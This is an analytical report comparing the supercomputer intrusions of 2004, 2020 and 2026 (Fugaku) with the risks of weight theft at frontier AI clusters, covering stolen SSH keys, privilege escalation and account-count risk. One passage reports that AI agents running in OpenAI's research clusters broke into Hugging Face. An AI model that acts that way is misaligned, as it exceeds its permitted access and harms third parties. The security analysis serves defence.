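# What Supercomputer Intrusions Can and Cannot Tell Us About Threats to Frontier AI Clusters

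## What is being compared, and what would it mean for one to predict the other?

A supercomputer is a large group of computers joined by a very fast network so that they can work on one problem. Most supercomputers open to researchers are in high-performance computing (HPC) centres, usually academic or government sites where people from many institutions share the machines. Intruders have broken into these centres repeatedly, most notably in 2004, 2020 and November 2026, and the break-ins are among the best-documented intrusions into large computing clusters.

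A frontier AI cluster is a large group of linked AI processors on which a company trains or runs its most capable models. Much of its hardware and software is similar to a supercomputer's. But it also holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Weight theft means copying the weights out of their owner's control without permission.

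The public record of intrusions is much thinner for AI clusters than for supercomputers, so the supercomputer cases are a natural basis for forecasting threats to AI clusters. Whether they can support such a forecast depends on how the two kinds of cluster work and on what "predict" means here.

### How an HPC centre works

*High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides an HPC system into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. A researcher's computing job involves all four, though she sees only some of them.

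She connects from her own laptop over SSH (Secure Shell, the usual protocol for encrypted remote login) to a login node, the machine through which users enter. There she edits files, compiles her program and writes a short script stating how many machines she needs and for how long. She submits the script to the scheduler, a program such as Slurm or Kubernetes that queues everyone's jobs and assigns each to free compute nodes. A centre may have anywhere from a handful to tens of thousands of compute nodes, which exchange data over a fast interconnect such as InfiniBand.

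All the nodes read and write the same storage, including the home directories where users keep personal files. Guo and colleagues explain that on most HPC file systems, each node's operating system enforces the rules on who may read what. A rogue machine that attaches to the file system therefore controls everything on it.

Administrators work from a management network, which holds the scheduler, the account directory and the configuration of every node. Ordinary users have no direct route to it, and administrators reach it through a bastion host (a guarded gateway machine) or a virtual private network (VPN) with its own login. Only the access zone is meant to be reachable from outside, but in November 2026 an intruder reached the operations network of Fugaku, the Japanese national supercomputer, from a public status page.

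Speed influences most of these choices. Many centres route large data transfers around the ordinary firewall, which would slow them down. Patching is also harder. James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response to the 2020 intrusions, recalled in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) that emptying the university's machine of running jobs could take a week or more, which made it hard to update the machine more than once a year.

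### Keys, root access and lateral movement

SSH keys let a user copy files and run remote jobs without typing a password each time. She runs a program that makes a pair of files, one public and one private. She copies the public file to every machine she wants to reach and keeps the private one. When she logs in, her computer uses the private file to produce a signature, which the remote machine checks against the public file. The private file never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper learns nothing useful.

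Somebody who copies the private file can log in as its owner, unless a passphrase or second factor stops them. A passphrase encrypts the file, so a thief has to guess it before the key works. The program that makes the key asks for a passphrase, but it accepts an empty one, and by default it doesn't check whether the passphrase is hard to guess. As Davenport points out, the administrator of the remote machine holds only the public file and cannot tell whether the private one has a passphrase, or even which computer it is on.

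A key to one supercomputer is often stored on another. Researchers tend to start on a university machine and move up to regional and national ones, collecting accounts as they go, and they keep SSH keys in their home directories so that they can move data between sites. Next to the keys is a list of the machines the user has connected to, and often a settings file with the username and key for each. Davenport describes these two files as very useful to an attacker.

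The Fugaku case gives an idea of how often users leave private keys without a passphrase. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026) that the intruder collected 430 private keys from users' home directories, 233 of which had no passphrase.

Root is the administrator account on Linux, the operating system that nearly all of these machines run. A user with an ordinary account can read their own files and any that others have shared, while a user with root access can read everyone's files, install programs, and edit the logs that would record these actions. Intruders usually start with an ordinary account and then exploit a software flaw to gain root access, which security staff call privilege escalation.

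Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from the first compromised machine or account to others. On a supercomputer, an intruder with a stolen key can log in to a login node. Root access on that node lets them read hundreds of home directories and use the keys stored there to log in to machines at other institutions.

### How a frontier AI cluster works

Companies publish less about their clusters than HPC centres do, and what they publish soon goes out of date. Still, enough is public to trace a job through one in the same way.

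*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation). The larger had trained some of Meta's well-known language models. The paper describes Meta as deliberately "leaning into" the HPC way of doing things. Users submit shell scripts to Slurm and have home directories on shared storage. An Ethernet network carries scheduling and storage traffic, and a separate InfiniBand network links the processors. Together, the two clusters took in more than 11,000 jobs a day. These were general research clusters, and one that a company reserves for a single giant training run may look less like a university's.

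OpenAI built its research clusters differently, but it has used Kubernetes for much the same job that Slurm does at an HPC centre. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes clusters on Microsoft's Azure cloud that staff reach through a VPN, with Kubernetes managing the workloads. In an older case study published by Kubernetes, OpenAI's head of infrastructure at the time said the company used the software mainly as a batch scheduler.

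Automated pipelines and AI models, as well as people, start work on these clusters. The pipelines build and test the infrastructure code and can reach stored secrets, so OpenAI restricts who may create or trigger them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that models were running code and using internet-connected tools inside the research clusters until July 2026. The company then paused such runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some runs have since resumed under tighter isolation.

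A large training job needs all its processors at once, so one failed part can leave thousands of them idle. To avoid starting over after a failure, the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that includes the weights so far. The cluster therefore has to keep producing the file that a thief would most want. Kokolis and colleagues report that checkpoints at Meta went either to the same shared storage that held home directories or to a separate bulk store.

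After training, copies of the weights spread further. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* says that weights must be online to be useful, both on the machines that answer customers' requests and on the research machines where staff develop the next model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting weights, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which are less guarded.

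### What the two share, and where they part

Supercomputers and AI clusters have much in common. Both use Linux, fast interconnects, schedulers, shared storage and a separate network for administrators. NVIDIA, which sells complete AI clusters, includes login nodes in its design that do the same work as those on a university's supercomputer. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs the supercomputer Fugaku, also runs RIKYU, a machine built from the kind of equipment AI companies buy. RIKEN (2026) describes it as having 1,600 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on an InfiniBand network. That is a tenth of the processor count of Meta's larger cluster. The November 2026 intrusion affected RIKYU too.

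Operators of both also dislike downtime. Meta's clusters ran at more than 80 per cent of capacity, and Kokolis and colleagues call any outage a major event. Jobs there could last up to seven days, about as long as at Bath. An administrator who wants to take machines offline for a patch will meet resistance in either place.

HPC centres and AI companies differ mostly in who is responsible for what. An HPC centre serves outsiders and leaves some of the security to them. RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021), the security white paper for Fugaku, makes the centre responsible for the machine and users responsible for their own accounts and credentials. An AI company employs most of its users and can give them orders. OpenAI keeps credentials in a central service, requires more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds weights, and grants that access only for a limited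 time.

HPC centres and frontier AI clusters can also differ in how they handle outgoing traffic. Moving large data sets in and out is part of an HPC centre's purpose, while OpenAI's research environment blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only listed destinations. An HPC centre also has no close equivalent to the machines that serve a model to the public, which must hold the weights while answering requests from strangers.

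All of this is the companies' own account of the defences they set out to build. The design allows for exceptions, which OpenAI says are sometimes vital for research. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges (access that people or programs hold even when they don't need it). So its clusters had at least some of both until that summer, and an HPC administrator would recognise both.

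### A test in four stages

An intrusion involves several steps, and a past supercomputer case may be a good guide to one step of an attack on an AI cluster but useless for the next. The claim that AI clusters will be hacked because supercomputers were is too vague to be right or wrong, so it helps to divide an intrusion into four stages and compare each one separately.

| Stage | What the intruder does | A possible cause at an HPC centre |
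|---|---|---|
| Entry | Gains a first account or machine | A public web page with a path to the operations network |
| Spread | Moves to other machines, or becomes root | Private keys without passphrases in home directories |
| Objective | Does what they came to do | Processor time that anyone can turn into money |
| Exit | Gets the proceeds out | Outgoing connections that the centre leaves open |

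A past supercomputer intrusion predicts a given stage of a future attack on an AI cluster only if the cause of success at that stage is present in both systems. A cause is a condition without which the stage would have failed. A shared cause means that the same stage could succeed again. It doesn't show how often anyone will try, because a list of known break-ins leaves out failed attempts and intrusions that nobody noticed.

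For a stolen key, the comparison has to specify every condition that makes the attack work, since "they both use SSH" would make almost any two systems seem comparable. An intruder can use a stolen private key to reach another machine if the key is stored where the intruder can read it, no passphrase protects it, and the other machine requires nothing more. Meta's clusters had home directories on shared storage, so a key left in one would be exposed in much the same way as at a university. Whether it has a passphrase depends on the user's habits, unless the company intervenes. A company can do most about the last condition. At OpenAI, an outsider with a stolen key would still have to get past the VPN, and might find that the owner's access had expired. An intruder who is already inside faces fewer of these obstacles. The supercomputer cases are therefore a good guide to how a stolen credential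 helps an intruder spread, but a weaker one to whether it lets an outsider in.

Press reports in 2020 attributed that year's intrusions to cryptocurrency mining, which here means using other people's processors to earn digital coins. If the reports were right, the intruders wanted processor time, which earns them money only while they have access. AI clusters have plenty of processor time, so the case suggests that somebody might steal it there. But it provides almost no evidence about weight theft. A weight thief wants one copy, keeps it after losing access to the cluster, and needs suitable hardware to use it. Stolen weights also have to leave the cluster as a very large file, whereas mining software sends out short messages.

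The same case is still evidence of how intruders get in and spread. An intruder who gained root access in order to mine cryptocurrency could have read every file on the machine.

The test needs a known cause, though, and the record doesn't always include one. Davenport and others doubted the mining story and thought it might be camouflage. Davenport also reported in 2026 that the unclassified community still did not know how the 2020 attack had worked. The Bath team never identified the flaw that gave the intruders root, and without knowing it, nobody can check whether AI clusters had the same flaw. The intruders probably used stolen keys to move from centre to centre, and that method is easier to compare.

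## What happened in the supercomputer intrusions of 2004, 2020 and 2026?

In all three cases, investigators learned more about how the intruders moved than about their motives. Only the 2004 case has a known culprit, and the objectives of the 2020 and 2026 intruders can only be inferred from what they touched.

### 2003–2005: stolen passwords

The 2004 break-ins at supercomputing centres were part of a longer series. *FBI Major Case 216* (Ricker, Barlow and Adams, 2008) reports that the series ran from August 2003 to March 2005 and involved more than a thousand sites in the United States and Europe, including high-security military sites, federal research laboratories, universities, companies and private individuals' computers. The case study comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose security staff worked on the investigation with the FBI.

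The intruder's main tool was an altered copy of the SSH program. When a researcher uses a password to log in from one supercomputer to another, the SSH program on the first machine encrypts the password and sends it to the second. The altered copy recorded the password before encrypting it, so the encryption did not protect it. The connection then went through as usual, and the researcher had no reason to suspect anything.

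An ordinary user can't replace a program that everyone on the machine shares, so the intruder first needed root access. He got it through local flaws, which only someone with access to an account on the machine can exploit. An administrator who trusts the account holders has less reason to fix local flaws quickly than flaws that anyone on the internet could exploit, but a stranger with a user's password can exploit local flaws too.

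These steps formed a loop. A stolen password gave the intruder an ordinary account, a local flaw turned the account into root access, and root access let him install the altered SSH program. The program then collected passwords for other sites, where he could start again. He moved this way among the sites of TeraGrid, a network linking American supercomputing centres, and on to Stanford University and other sites. The same method worked wherever a user from one site had an account at another and a machine there had an unpatched flaw.

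The clearest theft was from Cisco, a large maker of network equipment. The company reported that somebody had taken some of its source code, which later appeared online. Elsewhere the damage was mostly the time staff spent investigating, notifying other sites and users, and cleaning and securing their machines. Participants in the investigation estimated the total cost in the millions of dollars, according to Ricker and colleagues. At its peak, the case occupied 50 federal agents.

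Investigators at first thought a foreign state might well be behind the attacks, which helps explain why the US Departments of Energy and Defense took an interest. They traced the attacks instead to a 19-year-old in Uppsala, Sweden, who used the nickname Stakkato and had begun at 16. A court convicted him of breaking into several Swedish university networks. In 2008 the FBI was still investigating him over the Cisco code.

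One teenager could reach a thousand sites through the loop because researchers with accounts at several sites had already connected those sites to one another. The number of sites is therefore poor evidence of an intruder's resources or his objective, since the loop would also have led him to sites where he wanted nothing in particular.

### May 2020: the view from Bath

In May 2020 intruders moved between European centres with stolen SSH credentials and reached about a dozen systems. One was Balena at the University of Bath, and Davenport has published an hour-by-hour account of his university's response. Balena was small. It had about 400 users, half of them students, and 3,000 processor cores, compared with 120,000 in ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

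When the attack came, Bath had no IT staff on campus because of the Covid pandemic. The university was about to hold examinations through its online learning system for the first time, starting on Monday 18 May. The supercomputer's manager was on paternity leave, and the university had no explicit plan for a security incident on the machine.

The first warning reached Bath late on Monday 11 May, in an e-mail from a working group of the regional and national centres. The absent manager forwarded it to the system administrator at 23:23. Its subject line mentioned "issues" with ARCHER and possibly with a second machine, Cirrus. Davenport considers this a weak way to announce an attack. Fourteen hours later, the administrator, the university's IT security manager and a research software engineer opened a group chat about it and asked Davenport to take charge.

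By late afternoon on Tuesday they had found one account that also gave access to Balena, and had notified the computer security response team for British higher education. At 18:04 the administrator reported no sign that anyone had gained root access, but recommended blocking outgoing connections to stop an intruder from using Balena to reach the next site. Davenport agreed three minutes later. That night he approved a message telling the response team that intruders had reached both Balena and the university's general Linux service.

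The message didn't arrive. On Wednesday morning Davenport discovered that mail filters were classifying all the e-mails about the incident as spam. At 14:40 the administrator concluded that intruders had compromised Balena, less than 21 hours after he had seen no sign of it. The machine was offline by 15:27.

Late that evening, staff at Isambard, the regional supercomputer that Bath's researchers also used, suggested disabling every SSH key because the intruders had probably used keys to spread. Davenport noted that this would cause users a lot of trouble. Shortly before midnight, another message described two hidden files that the intruders had left on other machines.

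One of the files, called .fonts, had the setuid setting, which makes a program run with its owner's rights instead of those of the person who starts it. If root owns such a file, anyone who runs it gets root access. The other, .low, was probably a kit for altering logs. The message included a digital fingerprint of each file so that administrators could search for exact copies, and a warning that the intruders might have compiled the files separately on each machine, which would change the fingerprints. Davenport told his team not to bother with the fingerprints, since nobody has a legitimate use for a setuid file called .fonts.

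These files helped find the intruders but didn't show how the intruders had first become root. On a normal Linux system, a user needs root access to create a setuid file that root owns. The .fonts file was therefore probably a way to regain root access, and the flaw that had first made it possible was still unknown. After a call with the response team for higher education on Thursday afternoon, the Bath team still didn't know how the exploit worked.

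The team also had to decide who should change their passwords. Bath used a single login for almost everything, so a password typed on Balena would also give access to its owner's e-mail and examinations. The team had no evidence that the intruders had installed a program to collect passwords, but couldn't rule it out. Standard practice would have been to make all 25,000 university users change their passwords, and the examinations were a few days away. Davenport limited the change to people who had used Balena while it was under attack, a period the team later gave as 3 to 15 May. He has since written that the team should have been clearer about who was in that group.

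Restoring Balena took another week. The company that had assembled it had gone into liquidation, and Balena ran an old version of Scientific Linux, 6.9. The administrator tried to rebuild the machine with version 6.10 but had trouble with the file system, which came from a different supplier. On Wednesday 20 May the team gave up on 6.10 and chose an updated 6.9. Nobody knew what the flaw was, so there was no guarantee that the newer version fixed it. Balena returned to service on Friday 22 May, after just under nine days offline.

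Bath therefore reopened its supercomputer without knowing whether the intruders could become root again in the same way. The team seems to have had no alternative except staying offline indefinitely. Davenport thinks the flaw was a zero-day, one the software's makers didn't know about and hadn't fixed. If so, more frequent updates wouldn't have kept the intruders out either.

### How the 2020 warnings travelled

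The intruders seem to have been in Germany before they reached Britain, probably through ARCHER. Somebody in Germany therefore knew about the attack while British centres could still have prepared for it. ARCHER depended for its warning on Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer that happened to have customers in both countries. The German centre at Jülich told Cray's German branch, which told Cray's British branch, which told ARCHER.

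Communication was little better within Britain, which then had about 40 university supercomputers, about six regional ones and one national one. Davenport complains that the group of regional centres kept information to itself. Bath heard because its manager belonged to the group through Isambard, and universities without such a link were much worse off. On the Friday, advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, reached a mailing list for supercomputing staff. Bath's IT security manager wasn't on the list, so Davenport forwarded the advice to him.

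News of the incident also went no higher than the director of Bath's IT department. The university's chief executive was angry to have been left out, and the senior academic responsible for research learned of the incident through a rumour, eight days after the first e-mail.

As soon as the intruders had a researcher's credentials, they could move between the centres where that researcher had accounts. Warnings depended on professional contacts, which linked fewer sites than researchers' accounts did and worked more slowly. Even a centre with good defences would have been vulnerable, because it could not control how well other centres protected its users' keys.

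The intruders' objective is less clear. Davenport doubted the press reports of cryptocurrency mining, and told the university's leadership on 19 May that there was evidence the intruders had done preparatory work, but no evidence either way about whether they had taken anything. Bath's policy was to keep sensitive data off Balena, so there may have been little on it worth stealing apart from processor time and its users' access to other machines.

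### November 2026: Fugaku's public status page

Fugaku, in Kobe, is the fastest supercomputer in Japan. Universities and companies throughout the country use it, and it is the core of a national system that links research computers over a fast network. Its operator, RIKEN, described the November 2026 intrusion in notices on 16 and 20 November and in a report to a committee of Japan's science ministry on 3 December. The accounts mostly build on one another, but the December report contradicts what the first notice implied about the cause of the intrusion.

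The intruder was active from 10 to 13 November, beginning with a public web dashboard that displayed Fugaku's operating status. From there the intruder reached the internal operations network and took control of several servers. RIKEN later found that the intruder had planted or changed scripts on some of them.

In its first notice, RIKEN said it was still investigating the method, but the first remedy it listed was to deal with the software flaw that the intruder had exploited. 日本時事新聞's *スパコン「富岳」に不正アクセス、運用を停止 利用者4597人の情報や外部接続の鍵が流出の恐れ* (2026), a detailed account of that notice, reasonably attributed the intrusion to a flaw. On 3 December, RIKEN told the committee that the intruder had taken advantage of a combination of separate settings and that no software flaw was involved.

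Settings that each look reasonable can be dangerous in combination. For example, a web server might be allowed to fetch status data from inside the network, using an account that can also run commands there. Either permission might pass a review, but together they could let a stranger in. This example is hypothetical, because RIKEN hasn't published the actual settings. The correction matters because, with a software flaw, operators elsewhere could check whether they run the same version and install the fix. No patch would have protected Fugaku, and other operators can't tell from a version number whether they have a similar problem.

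Five days before the intrusion began, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office warned businesses about attacks of this general sort. 日本時事新聞 reported that the office believed attackers were searching public websites on a large scale, probably with the help of AI. The office described break-ins through administration screens open to the internet and through functions not meant for outsiders, and it asked organisations to check what they exposed. RIKEN hasn't said whether Fugaku's intruder used AI.

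凤凰网's *日本顶级超算“富岳”遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Nikkei Asia, says that Professor Katsunari Yoshioka of Yokohama National University questioned whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet, given that the intruder had reached several servers. It also reports that RIKEN acknowledged spending little on security compared with Fugaku's other running costs. Fugaku's budget for the 2026 financial year was about 14 billion yen (roughly $88 million), including about 13 billion for electricity, utilities and other operating expenses. The small share doesn't prove that RIKEN spent too little on security, since most costs would look small next to a supercomputer's electricity bill.

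### From the operations network to the users' keys

The intruder stole a key that gave administrator access to Fugaku's servers, according to Japan's science minister, Yoshihiro Seki. He told reporters on 17 November that his ministry had learned of the theft three days earlier, 日本時事新聞 reported. The key would probably have let the intruder read users' home directories, but RIKEN hasn't published the order of events, and the intruder may have reached the directories in some other way.

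RIKEN and the outside contractor that maintains the operations system noticed suspicious traffic on 12 November and began to investigate. They confirmed the intrusion at 16:33 the next day. The table below uses the timetable in RIKEN's first notice to show the steps that followed and how long after the confirmation each one came.

| Date and time | What RIKEN did | Time since confirmation |
|---|---|---|
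| 13 November, 20:59 | Reported to the science ministry | 4½ hours |
| 13 November, 22:07 | Isolated the system that the intruder had come through | 5½ hours |
| 14 November, 04:30 | Suspended Fugaku's service and cut off outside access | 12 hours |
| 14 November, 20:20 | Replaced the administrators' keys | 28 hours |
| 15 November, 10:51 | Told the other institutions in the national computing system | 42 hours |
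| 15 November, 16:18 | E-mailed users, stopped all jobs and disabled all users' login keys | 48 hours |
| 16 November, 17:55 | Reported to the privacy regulator | 73 hours |

RIKEN moved faster to contain the damage on its own machine than to warn others. Cutting off outside access to Fugaku could not stop an intruder from using copied keys on machines elsewhere. Only the operators of those machines or the account holders could disable the keys. RIKEN took 42 hours to officially notify the other institutions and 48 to notify users. In the meantime, anyone with a copied key could try it on a machine whose owner did not know it was at risk.

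Jobs also kept running for almost 36 hours after RIKEN cut off outside access. A queued job doesn't need its owner to be logged in, so an intruder's job could in principle keep running after the intruder lost access. RIKEN hasn't reported that this happened at Fugaku.

Users began posting on X about the warning e-mail on 15 November, before RIKEN announced the intrusion, and RIKEN confirmed the next day that the e-mail was genuine. Other centres reacted quickly. On the day of the announcement, Kyoto University decided to require a second login factor so that nobody could use keys from Fugaku to enter Kyoto's supercomputer, according to 凤凰网.

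### What the intruder may have taken from Fugaku

RIKEN believes the intruder may have taken personal data on 4,222 Fugaku users. Its first notice listed names, e-mail addresses and user IDs. After analysing its logs again, partly with AI, RIKEN added postal addresses, affiliations, telephone numbers and the type of identity document each person had shown. It found no sign that copies of the identity documents had leaked.

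The break-in at Fugaku may also have exposed the names and e-mail addresses of up to 375 users of RIKYU, RIKEN's new AI supercomputer, because both machines' user details were in the same authentication system. RIKYU had been in full operation for only a month. RIKEN hasn't reported that the intruder entered RIKYU, so the case isn't evidence of a break-in at a cluster of AI processors. It does show that two machines with quite different hardware can have the same weakness if they use the same account directory.

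The 430 private SSH keys from Fugaku's home directories are probably the most dangerous loss, because 233 of them (54 per cent) had no passphrase and could be used immediately. RIKEN's first notice also mentioned access keys, which are credentials for cloud services and the like, but the later breakdown counts only private SSH keys.

In its first notice, RIKEN reported attempts to connect to other systems with some of the stolen credentials. Four days later it reported traces of outside connections. 神戸新聞's *スパコン「富岳」不正アクセスで認証情報430件流出 理研が調査委員会を設置へ* (2026), a story in the local newspaper, took this to mean that the intruder had connected. In its December report, RIKEN again described attempts. A log can show a connection even if the machine refused the login, so the two descriptions may refer to the same events. RIKEN hasn't named the systems or made clear whether any of the logins succeeded.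 This is the most important gap in the case, because a successful login would mean that the intrusion had spread to another institution, as the earlier ones did.

The intruder may also have taken files that users had stored on Fugaku. As of 3 December, RIKEN still had no specific evidence that research results had left the machine. This does not show that none did, because the intruder had altered some of the servers and may have edited their logs as well.

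RIKEN hasn't identified the intruder or suggested a motive. It has given information to two prefectural police forces and plans an investigation committee with outside experts. Fugaku was still offline on 5 December, three weeks after the shutdown, and RIKEN had set no date for its return. RIKEN's conditions for reopening include rebuilding servers and separating public services from the management network.

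### What recurred, and what was new in 2026

Credentials that opened machines at other institutions were valuable to the intruders in all three cases. In 2003–2005 the intruder had to wait for people to type their passwords, but in 2026 the credentials were stored in files and the intruder could collect hundreds within four days. RIKEN's count also shows what share of the collected keys had no passphrase, whereas the 2020 responders could only describe such keys as the likely means of spread. The count covers only the keys that the intruder collected at one centre, so the share may be different elsewhere.

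The earlier intruders logged in as ordinary users and then looked for a flaw that would give them root access. The Fugaku intruder instead got in on the administrators' side, through a web page that needed no account, and from there reached users' files. Strong checks on users at the login node would have done little to stop this. They matter more at other institutions, where someone may try to log in with one of the stolen keys.

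The loop of 2003–2005 is clear enough for an operator to check whether each of its conditions exists on another cluster. Operators can't do the same for the 2020 intrusions because the step by which the attackers gained root is missing from the record. For Fugaku, RIKEN has disclosed the type of cause but not the details, which its committee may still provide.

| Stage | 2003–2005 | May 2020 | November 2026 | Recurred or new in 2026 |
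|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A user's stolen password | Probably a user's SSH credential, stolen at another centre | A public status page and a combination of settings | New: the intruder needed no user account to get in |
| Spread | Local flaws gave root access; an altered SSH program collected passwords for other sites | An unidentified flaw gave root access; SSH keys probably led to other centres | Control of several internal servers; theft of an administrator key and 430 users' keys; attempts to connect elsewhere | Recurred: users' credentials offered a way into other institutions. New: the intruder started on the administrators' side |
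| Objective | Cisco's source code in one case; unclear at most sites | Disputed | Unknown | Recurred: no established motive for most of the activity |
| Exit | The Cisco code appeared online | No evidence at Bath of whether anything left | RIKEN assumes that personal data and keys leaked; no specific evidence that research results did | New: a published count of the stolen keys |

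## Who has accounts on each kind of cluster, and how much does a smaller user population help?

The intruder of 2003–2005 logged in with users' passwords, and the intruders of 2020 probably got in with users' SSH keys. Because every account on a cluster is a possible way in, an AI company that gives accounts mostly to its own staff has an advantage over a centre that serves researchers from all over a country. However, an attacker who targets the company specifically can cancel most of that advantage.

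### The users of an HPC centre

RIKEN runs Fugaku, but Japanese law makes the machine a shared national facility, and a separate body, the Research Organization for Information Science and Technology, selects and supports its users, as 日本時事新聞 explained. Access has been widening. In June 2025 RIKEN R-CCS, the RIKEN centre that operates Fugaku, signed a letter of intent with the European Union's supercomputing body to open the machine to more institutions in a joint European–Japanese project. Money is part of the reason. 凤凰网 reported that government support for Japanese research institutes has stopped growing, so they look for partnerships with companies, and that RIKEN had made Fugaku easier for outsiders to access.

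Students are a large group of users at university centres, including Bath. They leave after a few years, and someone has to remember to close their accounts.

Most of these people connect from computers the centre doesn't manage, and many have accounts at other centres, as Davenport described. Those accounts weaken the protection a small centre might expect from its size, because an intruder needs only one user with accounts at both centres to move between them. Bath's Balena had less than a tenth as many users as Fugaku, but the 2020 intruders still reached it.

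### The users of a frontier AI cluster

An AI company gives cluster accounts to its researchers and engineers, and to some contractors and vendors. If it rents its processors, the cloud provider's staff maintain the machines. The company usually issues its employees' laptops, so it can encrypt them, update them and lock one that goes missing. An HPC centre can't do this to a visiting professor's laptop. Employees also have less reason than academics to hold accounts on other organisations' clusters, so the route that led intruders to Bath is less likely to exist.

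Contractors and vendors are the exception, since they often work for several clients and may use their own employer's equipment. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) describes a reported case from April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was releasing only to selected customers. Using a model isn't the same as copying its weights, but the case shows that a list of a company's employees is a poor guide to who can gain access.

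No frontier AI company appears to publish how many people can log in to its clusters or reach its weights. The closest estimates come from a 2025 argument on the forum LessWrong between Oliver Habryka, who runs it, and Anthropic staff. In its security policy, Anthropic did not promise to withstand attacks by "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Habryka and the people he consulted had assumed this meant 50 to 100 people. He thought the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if it also included staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models.

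An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood the phrase to mean people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such access, and expected that most people with it worked at Anthropic. He gave no number, so both of Habryka's figures remain an outsider's guesses.

One side counted people allowed to read the weights, and the other counted people able to log in to a machine that holds them. The supercomputer cases are a reason to count the second group as well, because the intruder of 2003–2005 repeatedly used ordinary accounts to gain root access. The Anthropic employee guessed that people with a login but no permission to read the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out. He may be right, but the difficulty would come from other defences, not from the number of accounts.

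### The chance that at least one account falls

A simple formula shows how much the number of accounts matters. Suppose that an attacker has a chance *p* of taking over any given account in a year. The account stays safe with probability 1 − *p*. If the accounts are independent, all *n* of them stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that the attacker gets at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

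The table applies this to RIKEN's count of 4,222 Fugaku users and to two hypothetical AI clusters with 300 and 50 accounts. The values of *p* are invented, because nobody has published real ones.

| Accounts (*n*) | Chance for each account (*p*) | Chance that at least one falls | Average number that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,222 | 0.1% | 98.5% | 4.2 |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 300 | 2% | 99.8% | 6 |
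| 50 | 2% | 64% | 1 |

If an attacker tries every user with the same modest effort, and each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, cutting the accounts from Fugaku's 4,222 to 300 reduces the chance of at least one success from near-certainty to about one in four. When the chance per attempt (*p*) is small, the result depends almost entirely on the number of accounts (*n*) multiplied by *p*. Fugaku has about 14 times as many accounts as the smaller cluster, so an attacker who raises *p* 14-fold, from 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, cancels the whole benefit. At 2 per cent, the smaller cluster is more likely to be compromised than Fugaku was at 0.1 per cent.

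A determined attacker can raise *p*. AI researchers put their names on papers, so an attacker can find out who works on what, send each of them a convincing message, and keep trying for months. Someone who wants only processor time has little reason to do this because another site will do just as well, but someone who wants a particular company's weights has to attack one of the few places that hold them. So even if anyone could measure a low *p* from the supercomputing record, it would be the wrong number to use for weight theft.

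The formula also treats all accounts as equally weak, which they never are. Suppose 299 of the 300 accounts have a *p* of 0.1 per cent and a contractor's account has a *p* of 20 per cent. The chance that at least one is compromised is then 41 per cent, up from 26 per cent if all 300 had a *p* of 0.1 per cent. Removing the contractor's account would reduce that chance more than removing 100 of the others.

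The assumption that accounts are compromised independently is also doubtful. If every employee logs in through the same service, one flaw in it exposes them all. In the extreme case where all 300 accounts are always compromised together, the chance of losing any is only 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who succeeds gets all 300. One compromised account can also lead to others, as happened with stolen passwords in 2003–2005. The formula also covers only attackers who come in through an account, and the Fugaku intruder did not need one.

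Even so, the last row of the table suggests that it helps to limit how many people can reach the weights. A company may need hundreds of people on its cluster, but the risk to the weights depends on only 50 accounts if no others can reach them and an intruder using one of the others can't become root on a machine that holds them. The determined attacker still has a 64 per cent chance of compromising at least one of those 50, so the company also needs defences that work after an account is compromised.

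### Intermediate sites

Some clusters have AI hardware, or even store a company's model weights, but their users are much like those of an HPC centre. The record of supercomputer intrusions applies most directly to these clusters.

RIKYU, RIKEN's AI supercomputer, has at most 375 users, close to the 300 in the imaginary cluster. They work on RIKEN's own research or on projects in two science ministry programmes, and outsiders pay 300 yen (about $1.90) before tax for each GPU-hour, 日本時事新聞 reported. But because RIKYU shared an authentication system with Fugaku, the number of RIKYU users didn't show how many ways there were to reach their details. RIKEN expects research on the two machines to go together, so a shared login was probably convenient for users.

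A university that buys AI processors is likely to offer them to the same students and visitors who use its supercomputer. Intruders could then get in and spread in almost the same ways as in 2020. They would find processor time and perhaps keys to other systems, but seldom a company's secret weights, because academics mostly work with their own models or with ones whose weights anyone can download.

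GPU clouds are harder to judge. A customer can limit its number of users, but it also depends on the provider's administrators, whom it didn't hire and may not be able to count. There is little public evidence about break-ins at these providers. A column by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) discusses an intrusion that year at Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting firm. As of its third notice, in September, Sakura had not disclosed who the attacker was, how they got in or whether they used a software flaw, so other providers can learn little from the case.

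Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, is the most striking intermediate site because it does hold a company's weights. Keating (2026), in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported that OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with an armed escort, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of NVIDIA's combined processor-and-GPU chips. By August, the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network and was running o3 on it (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

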